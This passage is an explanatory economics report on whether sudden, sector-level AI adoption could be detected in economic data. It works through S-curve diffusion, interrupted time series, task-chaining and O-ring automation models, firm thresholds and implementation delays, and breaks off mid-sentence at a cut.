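# Detecting sudden AI adoption in particular sectors from economic data

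## What an adoption jump is and what has to be true for one to be seen

A few firms usually try a new technology first while others wait, so the share using it climbs over years or decades. Economists call this process diffusion and track it by regularly asking firms or workers whether they use the technology. Artificial intelligence (AI) covers a wide range of software, from programs that help banks detect fraud to generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. The U.S. Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms about their AI use every two weeks, and its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share using AI between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026.

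AI adoption figures usually change slowly. If AI systems suddenly improved and an industry then adopted them within months instead of years, whether we could see this in economic data would depend on many things besides the AI, including what we count as a jump and where we look for it.

Statistical agencies would record such an event, if at all, by sector. A sector is an industry group in official statistics, such as "information" or "finance and insurance" in the North American classification, NAICS. Some sectors are very mixed. Professional services, for example, includes lawyers, accountants, advertising agencies, engineers and computer services firms (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). If law firms made up a tenth of the firms in that sector and their AI use rose from 20% to 60% in half a year, the sector's rate would rise by only four percentage points, which is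 easy to miss.

### Capability, use and effect

Discussions of AI and the economy often conflate what AI can do, who uses it and how much, and how that use affects output, prices and pay. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, sort public indicators roughly along these lines and expect them to move in that order: better and cheaper AI first, then broad adoption, then measurable productivity gains. They also caution against inferring one from another. A test may show that an AI system can finish a software task that takes a skilled person hours, but a firm still has to fit the system into its procedures and pay each time it runs.

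A sector's adoption rate is the share of its firms that report using AI, while intensity of use is how much those firms use it, measured in hours, spending or share of tasks. Adoption can be high while intensity is low. *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, in which 69% of firms actively used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Allen cites a November 2025 survey of workers with a similar pattern, in which about 41% used generative AI at work and 12% had used it daily in the previous week.

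A yes-or-no question about adoption can't show a jump in use once nearly everyone answers yes. *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AEA Committee on Economic Statistics' summary of a working session among economists, gives the example of business internet use, which went from minimal to near universal in the 1990s. By the end of 2000, 89% of US businesses with 100 or more employees had basic uses such as email, but only 13% had enhanced uses such as selling online. A later surge in enhanced uses would barely have changed the basic adoption rate. AI could follow the same pattern, and a jump in how intensively businesses use it might then matter more than the last few percentage points of adoption.

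The size of a jump also depends on how firms are weighted. An adoption rate can count every firm equally or weight each by its number of workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses the same survey to put US adoption at 18% when firms count equally and 32% when they are weighted by employment. The second figure is higher because large firms use AI more. In a sector where one company employs a third of the workers, that company's decision to adopt could raise the employment-weighted rate by about 33 points and leave the unweighted rate almost unchanged.

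### The S-curve

The usual path of an adoption rate is an S-curve: slow at first, steepest in the middle and slow again near its ceiling. Economists commonly write it as a logistic function:

A(t) = K / (1 + exp(-r(t - t0)))

Here A(t) is the adoption rate at time t, and K is the ceiling, the share of firms that will eventually use the technology. The growth rate r sets how quickly the curve climbs, and t0 is its midpoint, the date when adoption reaches half of K.

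Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted the formula to the spread of hybrid seed among American corn growers, area by area, and explained much of the difference in speeds and ceilings by how profitable the switch was. On the scale Griliches (1960) describes in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, an area with r at 1.00 a year took four years to go from 12% to 88% of its corn acreage planted with hybrid seed. With r at 0.5, it took eight years.

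A slower curve, with r at 0.6 a year and a ceiling of 100%, starts at 2% of firms. Rounded to whole numbers, adoption in successive years is 2, 4, 6, 11, 18, 29, 43, 58, 71, 82 and 89%. Adoption rises by less than two points in the first year and by fifteen in the seventh, although no new product arrived and r never changed. Somebody who had watched only the early years would surely report a sudden rush. A straight line through the first three figures would put the seventh at about 15%, but the curve gives 43%.

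The curve rises at a rate of rA(1 - A/K) a year. This rate is highest when A is half of K, where it equals rK/4, or 15 points a year in the example.

The ceiling K can change, however. Griliches observed that the ceiling for hybrid corn differed from place to place and would change as better hybrids arrived. The same could hold for AI, and a sudden rise in the ceiling would abruptly speed up adoption. Suppose a sector is at 35% adoption with a ceiling of 40%, because only two in five firms have work that present systems do well. With r at 0.6, adoption is rising by 2.6 percentage points a year and slowing. If a better system suddenly raises the ceiling to 80%, the same formula with the same r gives a rise of 11.8 points a year.

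### Level shifts, slope changes and jumps

Statisticians who study the effect of a dated event on a series, such as a new law or a hospital policy, distinguish two kinds of change. Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, write the standard model as

Y(t) = b0 + b1 t + b2 D(t) + b3 (t - T) D(t) + e(t)

where Y is the series, T is the date of the event, D is 0 before the event and 1 after it, and e is whatever the model leaves unexplained. The old trend is b0 + b1 t. Extended past T, it supplies the comparison: what would have happened without the event. The coefficient b2 measures a level shift, in which the series moves to a new level and then continues at its old rate of growth. The coefficient b3 measures a slope change, in which the series keeps its level at the moment of change but grows at a new rate afterwards.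 An analyst can allow for both, or set one of them to zero if the event should plausibly produce only the other, as *Effect size quantification for interrupted time series analysis* explains.

Suppose 20% of firms in a sector have adopted AI, and the share has been rising by two points a year. A level shift of ten points raises it to 30% at once, then to 32% and 34% over the next two years. A slope change from two points a year to six raises it to 26% after one year and 32% after two. Both paths reach 35% after two and a half years, so someone with only a single reading from that point could not determine whether adoption had jumped or had started growing faster.

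An adoption jump is a rise in a sector's AI adoption within about a year that would have taken several years at its earlier pace. The definition is based on size and speed, so either a level shift or a slope change can meet it. In the example, the first year of the level shift brings as much growth as six years at the earlier pace, and the first year of the slope change brings as much as three.

"Earlier pace" has to mean the sector's earlier r, its pace along its own S-curve. If it meant percentage points per year, every S-curve would produce jumps on its way up, and the term would be useless. Suppose adoption goes from 5% to 10% of firms in one sector in a year, and from 45% to 60% in another. Adoption doubled in the first sector and rose by three times as many points in the second, but we can't tell whether either sector jumped without knowing how its adoption changed the year before.

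| Year before | Year in question | Earlier r, per year | Years needed at that r | Adoption jump? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% to 5% | 5% to 10% | 0.75 | 1.0 | No |
| 4% to 5% | 5% to 10% | 0.23 | 3.2 | Yes |
| 31% to 45% | 45% to 60% | 0.60 | 1.0 | No |
| 40% to 45% | 45% to 60% | 0.20 | 3.0 | Yes |

The table assumes a ceiling of 100% and counts three years as "several", which is a fairly lenient convention. The ceiling is the more troublesome assumption, because the results depend on it and nobody knows what it is for AI in any sector. Suppose that only 65% of firms in the sector that went from 31% to 45% to 60% will ever have a use for AI. Its r would then be 0.90 in the earlier year and 1.67 in the later one. At the earlier rate, the later year's growth would have taken nearly two years, and it came when the curve should have been flattening. That still falls short of a jump, but the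 year no longer looks uneventful.

### Five premises

The claim that economic data could reveal a sudden, AI-driven change in a sector rests on five premises:

1. AI capability improves suddenly, or improves smoothly past a threshold that matters for some kind of work.
2. The improvement changes which way of doing that work is cheapest for a firm.
3. Many firms in one sector change what they do at about the same time.
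4. Their change moves at least one published series.
5. An analyst can tell the movement from noise and from the trend the sector was already on.

Each of these conditions can fail separately. Capability may grow steadily with no important threshold nearby, in which case adoption follows the S-curve without a jump. A system that can do the work may still cost more than the employee once the cost of integrating it is included.

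The spread of hybrid corn suggests that firms may not adopt a new technology together, even when it is clearly better. The new seed yielded some 15 to 20% more than the old, in good areas and poor ones alike. Griliches found that parts of Iowa had a tenth of their corn acreage in hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that level only after 1948, largely because breeders had to develop suitable strains for each locality. Even where good seed was on sale, farmers doubted it, and almost none of them planted their whole acreage with it at the first trial. AI software doesn't have to be adapted to local soils, so the comparison is loose, but businesses outside farming also doubt new technology and try it on a small scale first.

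Broad adoption may also leave other economic series unchanged. Yotzov and colleagues report a survey of executives in which 69% of firms were using AI, but nine in ten executives saw no effect on their own firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

To be seen, an adoption jump has to be distinguishable from other changes in the data, such as a change in survey wording. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking whether they used it in any business function. By Allen's calculation, reported adoption in manufacturing was 7.5 points, or 159%, higher in the new series than in the old. The most likely explanation for this level shift is that manufacturers were answering a broader question.

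All five premises must hold, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about a 33% chance. A flat series is also hard to interpret because any premise could have failed. AI may not have improved in the relevant way, or it may have improved but firms find it too expensive, or firms may have changed but the statistics measure the wrong thing. Evidence about each premise narrows down the explanations.

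### A hypothetical sector

A hypothetical sector illustrates the sizes involved. It has many firms of equal size, all of which start out needing the same amount of labour per unit of output. Within two quarters, the share of firms using AI rises from 20% to 50%. Each new adopter then needs 10% less labour per unit, and labour makes up 60% of costs. These numbers are invented, and the assumption that savings arrive as soon as a firm adopts is generous.

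Adoption in the hypothetical sector rises fast, from 20% to 50% in half a year. Hybrid corn went from 12% to 88% in four years, and a logistic curve with that growth rate (r = 1.00) and a ceiling of 100% takes about 1.4 years to climb from 20% to 50%.

The effect on the productivity figures is much smaller. Three firms in ten have cut their labour per unit by 10%, so the sector's average labour per unit falls by 0.30 × 10%, or 3%. Labour productivity, which is price-adjusted output per hour worked, is the inverse, so it rises by a factor of 1/0.97, or about 3.1%. Labour makes up 60% of unit costs, so an adopter saves 6% of its unit costs before it pays for the AI, and the sector saves 1.8%.

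A real jump early in the adoption curve can affect productivity only a third as much as an ordinary year in the middle of it. If each new adopter saves 10% of its labour, a sector that jumps from 5% to 10% adoption cuts its average labour per unit of output by 0.5%, while one that goes from 45% to 60% in an ordinary year cuts it by 1.5%.

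## How better AI can suddenly change what a firm does

A firm might reorganise its work within months because AI suddenly got much better, or because AI got slightly better and that was enough. Economists have recently worked out in some detail how a small improvement could have this effect.

### How suddenly AI improves

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into a single score for each AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score rose about 15 points a year from April 2024, nearly twice the earlier pace. An update from September 2026 puts the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score has therefore risen fairly steadily since it sped up in 2024.

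Scores on single tests can move far more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI system scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. The foundation later reported 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in early September. The September score comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On a different harness, with features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context, the same model scored 99.9% on the same day. Comparing 99.9% with July's 30.2% would credit the model with a gain that came partly from the harness. The distinction may not matter to a firm, since a better model or better software around it can make a piece of work cheaper to automate.

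The ARC-AGI-3 scores rise less abruptly when converted to odds, meaning the score divided by its distance from 100%. The odds grew by a factor of roughly three a month from March to July and slightly more slowly from July to September, even though the score gained about three times as many percentage points per month in the second period. Three scores from two companies' models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a test score can rise suddenly while the rate of improvement stays fairly constant, much as an adoption curve with a constant r has a steep middle. Although no job consists of solving ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, single tests are probably a closer analogy than a combined index, because firms buy help with particular work.

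*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to making very capable AI safe. The approach relies on the assumption that AI progress is roughly continuous, meaning that general capabilities won't make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. The paper's example of a large jump is a single step from current chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete. AI progress doesn't appear that discontinuous to Shah, Irpan and colleagues, but a far smaller jump could still transform an industry.

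Shah and colleagues also place no limit on how fast AI can progress in calendar time, because AI that automates research could accelerate progress. This matters for detection because economic statistics track changes over calendar time. Suppose capability rises by one unit with every tenfold increase in inputs, and that this increase takes two years at first but later only six months. Capability then rises four times as fast per quarter, even though it never jumps relative to inputs.

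### Chains of AI work

Even slow and smooth progress can change a firm's behaviour abruptly. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a firm whose work is a sequence of steps, all of which it must complete to produce anything. A worker can do a step by hand or give it to AI and check the result. AI succeeds at step i with probability

q_i = α^(d_i)

where α, between 0 and 1, is the general quality of AI, and d_i is how difficult step i is for it. With α at 0.9, AI succeeds 90% of the time at a step of difficulty 1 and 31% of the time at a step of difficulty 11. When it fails, the worker tries again. Success takes 1/q_i attempts on average, so if prompting AI and checking its output takes t_i of the worker's time, the expected cost of the step is t_i/q_i.

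The firm can also let AI run through several consecutive steps and have the worker check only the final output, an arrangement that Demirer and colleagues call a chain. Every step in the chain has to succeed in the same attempt, so a chain from step l to step r has an expected cost of

t_r / (q_l × ... × q_r)

A longer chain of AI steps is more likely to fail, but the worker doesn't have to check each step separately. In one illustration, a data scientist has AI run an analysis and draft the report on it. Checking the report takes the same effort as if AI had only drafted it, but the report is less likely to be right.

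The paper's example has three steps, which we can call slow, hard and easy, in that order. Costs are measured in the worker's time.

| Step | By hand | One AI attempt | AI's chance of success | Expected cost with AI | Cheaper on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 | By hand |
| Hard | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 | By hand |
| Easy | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 | AI |

A firm that decided on each step separately would give AI only the easy one, at a total cost of 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4. Having AI do all three steps in a chain costs 4 / (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90) = 15.6. The worker needs almost four attempts on average, but each costs only 4 units.

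Most of the saving comes from the slow step. AI does this step reliably, but checking the result takes as long as doing the work, so handing over the slow step alone saves nothing. Inside the chain, nobody checks it. The hard step goes to AI because it lies between the slow and easy steps. Chaining only the hard and easy steps would total 25 + 14.8, or 39.8, which is worse than having no chain.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that checking the final output will reveal any earlier mistake and take no longer than checking the last step alone. That seems optimistic for much office work, where a wrong figure from the first step can look plausible in the finished report. If checking the chain's output took 9.1 units instead of 4, the chain would take as long as deciding step by step. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains may take longer to check, but note that adding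 a step still saves time if the extra checking takes less time than the step would on its own.

The order of the steps matters too. In another of their examples, a workflow has two hard steps and two moderately easy ones. The easy steps each take 8 units by hand and 6 to check, and AI succeeds at each 70% of the time. If hard and easy steps alternate, it is cheapest for the firm to do everything by hand, at a total cost of 28. If the two easy steps are next to each other, the firm chains them and the total falls to 24.2. Economists often estimate an occupation's AI exposure, the share of its work that AI could do, but these two workflows have the same exposure and only the second uses AI.

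### Where the cheapest arrangement switches

To see what happens as AI improves, Demirer and colleagues take a workflow with only the hard step, now with difficulty 11, followed by the easy step, with difficulty 1. Three arrangements are each cheapest over some range of α:

- Both steps by hand cost 6 + 8 = 14.
- Giving AI the easy step costs 6 + 4/α.
- Chaining both steps costs 4/α^12.

| AI quality α | Cheapest arrangement | Work by hand | Prompting and checking | Total cost |
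|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Both by hand | 14.0 | 0 | 14.0 |
| 0.60 | AI does the easy step | 6.0 | 6.7 | 12.7 |
| 0.80 | AI does the easy step | 6.0 | 5.0 | 11.0 |
| 0.92 | AI does the easy step | 6.0 | 4.3 | 10.3 |
| 0.93 | Chain | 0 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 0.95 | Chain | 0 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 1.00 | Chain | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The firm starts using AI when α reaches 0.5, because 4/0.5 equals the 8 units that the easy step takes by hand. Until then, better AI saves it nothing. The firm switches again at about α = 0.924, where 4/α^12 falls below 6 + 4/α. AI's chance of success at the hard step is about 42% at that point and rises smoothly through it.

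An increase of 0.01 in α saves the firm about 0.05 units of time when α is just below 0.924, and about 1.3 units when it is just above. The saving is larger above 0.924 because AI then has to get through both steps in one attempt, and any improvement raises its chances at each.

### The division of work jumps, but the cost bends

The following implication for economic statistics is derived from the model and is not a finding of Demirer and colleagues. A firm that always picks the cheapest arrangement switches at the point where the old and new arrangements cost the same. When α passes 0.924, work by hand drops from 6 units to zero, while prompting and checking rises from 4.3 units to 10.3. The total is 10.3 units both just before and just after the switch.

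Labour is the model's only input, so labour productivity doesn't jump at the switch either, but starts to grow faster. An increase of 0.01 in α raises productivity by about 0.5% before the switch and by 13 or 14% afterwards. In an interrupted time series, this is a slope change. A level shift would require a sudden jump in AI quality itself. For example, if a new release raised α from 0.92 to 0.95 overnight, the cost would fall from 10.3 to 7.4 and productivity would rise by 40%.

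The amount of AI the firm uses does jump at the switch. Just before the switch, AI makes 1.1 attempts at a single step for each unit of output. Just after, it makes 2.6 attempts at two steps, so if every attempt runs through both, the firm uses nearly five times as much AI. A yes-or-no survey question about AI use would not detect the jump, because the firm has been answering yes since α passed 0.5.

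The claim that productivity only bends assumes that AI attempts cost nothing apart from the worker's time. Suppose the firm also pays 0.5 units for each step that AI attempts. It then switches a little later, when α is about 0.938, and its total cost is again the same just before and just after the switch, at 10.8 units. But its spending on AI rises from 0.5 units to 2.2, so the worker's time falls from 10.3 units to 8.6. Total cost still only bends, but labour productivity jumps by about 19% because the firm has replaced hours of work with purchases of AI.

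Reorganising also has a set-up cost. If that cost is 1 unit per unit of output, the firm will wait until the chain saves at least that much, which happens when α is about 0.932. Its running cost then drops at once from 10.3 to 9.3. Working hours spent on the set-up produce nothing to sell, so productivity may dip before it rises, which economists call the productivity J-curve.

*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) similarly finds that small changes in technology can noticeably alter people's work while hardly affecting costs, in this case by changing how firms divide tasks into jobs. In most circumstances, smooth technological change shifts the content of jobs in proportion to its size, but the saving from redrawing job boundaries is "second order". Roughly, a change half as large shifts job content half as much but saves only a quarter as much. In the model, firms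 reorganise abruptly when the number of different jobs changes, or when machines have standardised interfaces, which make it easier to split a job.

### Bundles and fixed costs

Chains depend on the order of steps, but the model in *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) produces abrupt automation without any particular order. It builds on an idea that Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, traces to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. If a product requires many steps and each has to go well, the qualities of the steps multiply, so one bad step can ruin the whole product. The name comes from the faulty O-ring that led to the Challenger disaster. In the model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one, the worker can spend more time on the rest and do them better, so automating one task changes the gain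 from automating the others.

An invented example shows how this can lead a firm to automate several tasks at once. A job has three tasks, and the worker's quality at each equals the share of the day spent on it. Perfect output would be worth 100. A machine does any one task at a quality of 0.5 and costs 10.

- With no machine, quality is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, and the output is worth 3.7.
- With one machine, the worker spends half a day on each remaining task. Quality is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, and the output is worth 12.5, or 2.5 after paying for the machine.
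- With two machines, the worker spends the whole day on the last task. Quality is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, and the output is worth 25, or 5 after paying for both.

Buying one machine would be a mistake, but buying two is worthwhile. If the machines had started out bad and gradually improved, the firm would have bought none until their quality reached about 0.49, then bought two at once.

*Workflows and Automation* (Trammell, 2026) gives another reason why partial automation may achieve little. Doing one task often makes a worker better at related ones, so workers may keep doing some tasks that a machine could do in order to be better at those it can't. Automating the first few tasks in such a group adds little or nothing to output, and automating the rest adds more.

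Fixed costs create thresholds of a different kind. Before AI can do a task, a firm may have to train or fine-tune a model for it, and this costs the same however often the firm performs the task. Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, build such costs into a theory of automation. In the simplest case, AI becomes the cheaper choice when

N > F / (w - c)

where N is how many times a year the firm performs the task, F is the yearly fixed cost, and w and c are the costs of doing the task once with labour and with AI. If F is $100,000 and AI saves 50 cents each time, a firm needs to perform the task more than 200,000 times a year. If F halves, so does the required volume.

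Lashkari and colleagues apply a fuller version to computer vision, estimating costs partly from a fine-tuning experiment. They find that scale accounts for about 63% of the differences between tasks in AI's advantage over labour. Starting from US data for 2023, they project that by 2035 automation will reach 23% of firms, which will account for 60% of employment. They call this rapid, although it is spread over twelve years. Each firm may cross its threshold abruptly, but large firms cross first as costs fall, and smaller ones follow. These results may be a poor guide to general-purpose AI because the vision systems need training for each task. A new model that could do the same work without that training would remove much of F at once, and many firms might then cross together.

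Firms can automate part of a task. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), a firm chooses how accurate an AI system to use, and greater accuracy costs more. The firm keeps paying for accuracy until the next improvement would cost more than the labour it saves, which may happen when AI does only part of the task. If accuracy gradually becomes cheaper, AI's share of the task can grow gradually too. Sudden changes are more likely where partial automation is of little use, as in a chain of steps that fails if one step does, or a job in which one badly done task spoils the others.

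### Evidence that firms chain

Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in two datasets. O*NET, a US government database, lists about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. The American Productivity & Quality Center's catalogue contains 13,482 steps in 525 groups of business processes, recorded by practitioners in the order they perform them. To find out which tasks AI actually does, the researchers used an Anthropic index that matches conversations with its chatbot Claude to O*NET tasks.

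If firms chain AI tasks, those tasks should appear next to each other. Runs of consecutive AI tasks averaged 1.45 tasks in O*NET and 1.16 in the catalogue, longer than in data shuffled at random 1,000 times. The runs are still very short, since an average of 1.45 means that at least 55% of the runs in O*NET consisted of a single task.

They also compared similar tasks in different occupations. After controlling for differences between groups of occupations or types of task, they found that a task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be an AI task if the task immediately before or after it was one. With the same controls, tasks two places away made no clear difference.

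The final prediction is that workflows use less AI when the tasks that suit it are scattered. The catalogue data fit this prediction. With the share of suitable steps held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in scatter was associated with 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations less AI use. In the O*NET data, the estimates were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

One weakness of the O*NET results is that the database doesn't record the order of tasks, so Demirer and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, for the most reasonable order. They reached the same conclusions with ten alternative prompts, and the method recovered much of the known order in other records of work. The catalogue has a real order but poorer information on AI. Demirer and colleagues had to match each of its steps to the most similar O*NET task, which left only 4% of steps with any recorded AI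 use, compared with 13% in O*NET.

A more serious problem is that the data don't show whether a worker checked the results between two AI tasks. If a worker did, the tasks are separate uses of AI rather than a chain. Neighbouring tasks may also suit AI for the same reasons, which the comparisons of similar tasks only partly rule out, and Demirer and colleagues describe their results as associations. Most importantly, they compare workflows with one another and don't follow any workflow as AI improves, so they provide some evidence that neighbouring steps matter, but none that firms switch abruptly when AI reaches a certain quality.

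### Why thresholds may not produce jumps

Adoption thresholds are common. A tractor becomes cheaper than a horse at a particular price and farm size, yet new technologies usually spread along smooth S-curves. A theory could therefore correctly predict an abrupt switch in every workflow without giving us reason to expect a visible jump in economic data.

Interdependence between tasks can also slow automation. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) studies AT&T, the largest US firm for most of the twentieth century, where telephone operators once made up more than half the workforce. Mechanical call switching dates from the 1880s, and AT&T began to introduce it in the late 1910s, but automating it took nearly a century because nearly everything else the company did was interdependent with call switching. In the chaining model, a firm adopts a cheaper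 arrangement at once and at no cost, but AT&T had to rebuild a production system around the machines.

A possible reply is that AI can improve at many kinds of work at once. A mechanical telephone switch does one thing, and a company has to install it exchange by exchange, while a new AI model may be better at writing, analysis and programming on the day of its release. Demirer and colleagues similarly argue that because AI's abilities are broad, an improvement can simultaneously change the best arrangement at several points in a firm's production.

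Their two-step example shows how much this might matter. Suppose a firm has three such workflows that differ only in how difficult the hard step is for AI, with difficulties of 5, 11 and 20. It would switch them to chains when α reached about 0.85, 0.92 and 0.96 respectively. If α rose by 0.02 a year, the second switch would come nearly four years after the first, and the third more than a year and a half after that. If a single release instead raised α from 0.84 to 0.96, all three workflows would switch together, and the total time needed to complete each of them once would fall by about a third.

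Thresholds can therefore produce a jump if AI quality rises quickly relative to the distance between them. Nobody has measured that distance in real workflows, and neither Epoch's index nor ARC-AGI-3 uses the same scale as α. AI's breadth also does little to solve the difficulty AT&T faced. A new release may improve every step overnight, but the firm still has to decide who checks the output, retrain those people and connect the new arrangement to the rest of the business.

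## When changes in single firms add up to a jump in a sector

A firm may hand a whole workflow to AI within a month, but a sector's adoption rate is an average over thousands of firms. If firms switch abruptly but in different months, the average still rises slowly. The sector's rate jumps only if many firms switch at about the same time.

### Adoption thresholds across firms

Economists often model the spread of a technology by giving each firm its own adoption threshold. Suppose a single number, a, measures how good and how cheap AI is, and a firm adopts as soon as a reaches its threshold. Thresholds differ because firms pay different wages, keep their data in different states and arrange their work differently. If F(a) is the share of firms with a threshold of a or less, the adoption rate at time t is

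A(t) = F(a(t))

and it rises at a speed of

dA/dt = f(a) × da/dt

Here f is the density of F, and it is high where many firms have similar thresholds. Adoption can therefore speed up because AI improves faster, or because AI, improving at its usual pace, reaches many firms' thresholds at about the same time.

Suppose thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0, and *a* rises from -0.25 to 0.25. If the standard deviation of the thresholds is 1, adoption goes from 40% to 60%. If it is 0.2, the same improvement takes adoption from 11% to 89%.

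An improvement of this size can also pass almost unnoticed if it comes before the crowded range.

| AI quality a | Adoption with a spread of 1 | Adoption with a spread of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| -1.0 | 16% | 0% |
| -0.5 | 31% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 99.4% |
| 1.0 | 84% | 100% |

If each row is a year, then for a long time hardly any firms in the sector with the narrow spread adopt AI, and then nearly all of them do within two years, even though AI improves by the same half unit every year.

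Oddly, this may not be an adoption jump, because the definition compares a sector with its own earlier pace. The logistic distribution, which looks much like the normal, makes the reason easier to see. If thresholds have a mean of m and a spread parameter of s, and a starts at zero and rises by v a year, then

A(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(vt - m)/s))

This is the familiar S-curve with a ceiling of 100% and r = v/s. A sector of very similar firms has a high r even when almost none of them have adopted. An analyst would struggle to estimate r this early, because at 0.6% adoption a survey of 1,000 firms would find only about six adopters.

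By the same formula, if a new release raises a by x overnight, the log-odds of adoption rise by x/s. At the earlier pace, that rise would have taken x/v years, however much the firms differ, because the spread s cancels out. A release therefore has to bring three years' progress in AI to produce three years' growth in adoption at once. If firms are more alike, the jump is bigger in percentage points and so easier to see, but it is no bigger relative to the sector's earlier pace.

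Faster progress has a similar effect. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities began rising nearly twice as fast in 2024. If firms' thresholds were spread evenly along that index, r would nearly double, and each year would bring almost two years' growth at the old pace. That would not count as a jump if "several years" means three.

Steady progress can still produce a jump in adoption if many firms have about the same threshold. Suppose 30% of a sector's firms use the same accounting package, whose AI features become worth using when a reaches 0.4. The thresholds of the other 70% have a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. If a starts at -0.25 and rises by 0.25 a year, adoption in successive years is 7, 11, 16, 52 and 58%. At the previous year's rate of growth in log-odds, the rise from 16% to 52% would have taken a little over four years.

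### From decision to use

Firms also need time to carry out a decision to adopt AI. Suppose a new release persuades most of a sector on one day, so that the share of firms that want to use AI goes from 11% to 89%. The share actually using it t years later is

11% + 78.9% × G(t)

where G(t) is the share of firms that need t years or less to implement their decision (the sum uses unrounded figures). If implementation takes between zero and two years, with every length equally likely, the overnight change turns into a steady climb of 39 points a year. In the terms used for interrupted time series, a level shift in decisions has become a slope change in use.

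| Months after the decision | One stage, lasting 0 to 2 years | Two stages, each lasting 0 to 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 11% |
| 6 | 30% | 20% |
| 12 | 50% | 50% |
| 18 | 70% | 80% |
| 24 | 89% | 89% |

The last column splits implementation into two stages, such as procurement and integration, whose lengths are independent. Someone who saw only these figures would probably mistake them for an ordinary S-curve and conclude that firms had decided one by one.

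Both versions still count as an adoption jump if the sector's earlier r was 0.6, because adoption would have taken about three and a half years to go from 11% to 50% at that rate. But if the longest implementations took six years instead of two, a single stage would bring adoption to only 24% after the first year. That increase is less than two years' growth at the earlier pace.

The jump blurs because delays vary between firms, not because they are long. If every firm needed exactly two years, the full jump would still appear, but two years late.

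### What brings firms together

Firms that buy from the same supplier may find AI worthwhile at the same time. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, model when an organisation would give a task to AI instead of an employee. Part of the cost of AI in their model is

T/n + M

where T is the fixed cost of developing the system, n is the number of deployments that share it, and M is the cost of running each one. Each new customer makes the system cheaper for the others, which Banerjee and Singh expect could set off a cascade of adoption across an industry. For example, suppose T is $10 million a year, M is $20,000, and the employee's work costs $100,000. With 50 customers, the system costs $220,000 each and nobody should want it. With 125 customers it costs as much as the employee, and with 500 it costs $40,000.

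This cascade happens only if the supplier charges its average cost. A supplier with patient investors can charge less from the beginning, so early customers don't have to wait for others to buy. Developers of general-purpose AI models spread their costs over so many customers that one more sector would hardly change the price. The cascade seems more likely with specialised products, such as software for a single kind of insurance claim.

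A supplier can also change how its customers work without any decision on their part. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes this happening with "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after OpenAI released them in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor give no figure for the rise, and these were individual users, not firms, but the new default apparently increased use quickly after a year of availability had failed to. A similar change in office software would make many firms use AI more at the same time, perhaps without changing the share of firms that say they use it.

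Price competition can add to the bunching. In the hypothetical sector described earlier, an adopter saves 6% of its unit costs before paying for AI. If adopters cut their prices by 4%, a rival with a profit margin of 3% starts losing money and has a new reason to adopt. The threshold model can include this pressure by letting adoption itself push firms towards their thresholds:

A = F(a + pA)

Here p is how far adoption by the entire sector would lower a firm's threshold. The speed of adoption becomes

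dA/dt = f / (1 - pf) × da/dt

With a normal distribution and a spread of 1, f is at most 0.40. At that maximum, a pressure of p = 1 makes adoption 1.7 times as fast as it would be without pressure, and p = 2 makes it almost five times as fast. If p is greater than about 2.5, the denominator reaches zero before f reaches its maximum, and adoption jumps from a low level to a high one while AI barely improves. With a spread of 0.2, this jump happens if p is greater than just 0.5.

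Imitation has the same effect in the equations. Beck, in *Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify*, argues that success stories from peers drive AI adoption more than better models do. This is a practitioner's opinion, but firms that can't judge a technology themselves have reason to look at what similar firms are doing.

Nobody has measured p for AI, and competition could make it negative. Early adopters may take customers from other firms, leaving those firms with less work over which to spread the fixed cost of AI and so less reason to adopt it. The share of firms using AI would then stall, although the employment-weighted share might keep rising if the adopters were hiring.

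A regulator's approval could bring firms together most abruptly. In Banerjee and Singh's model, an organisation uses AI if

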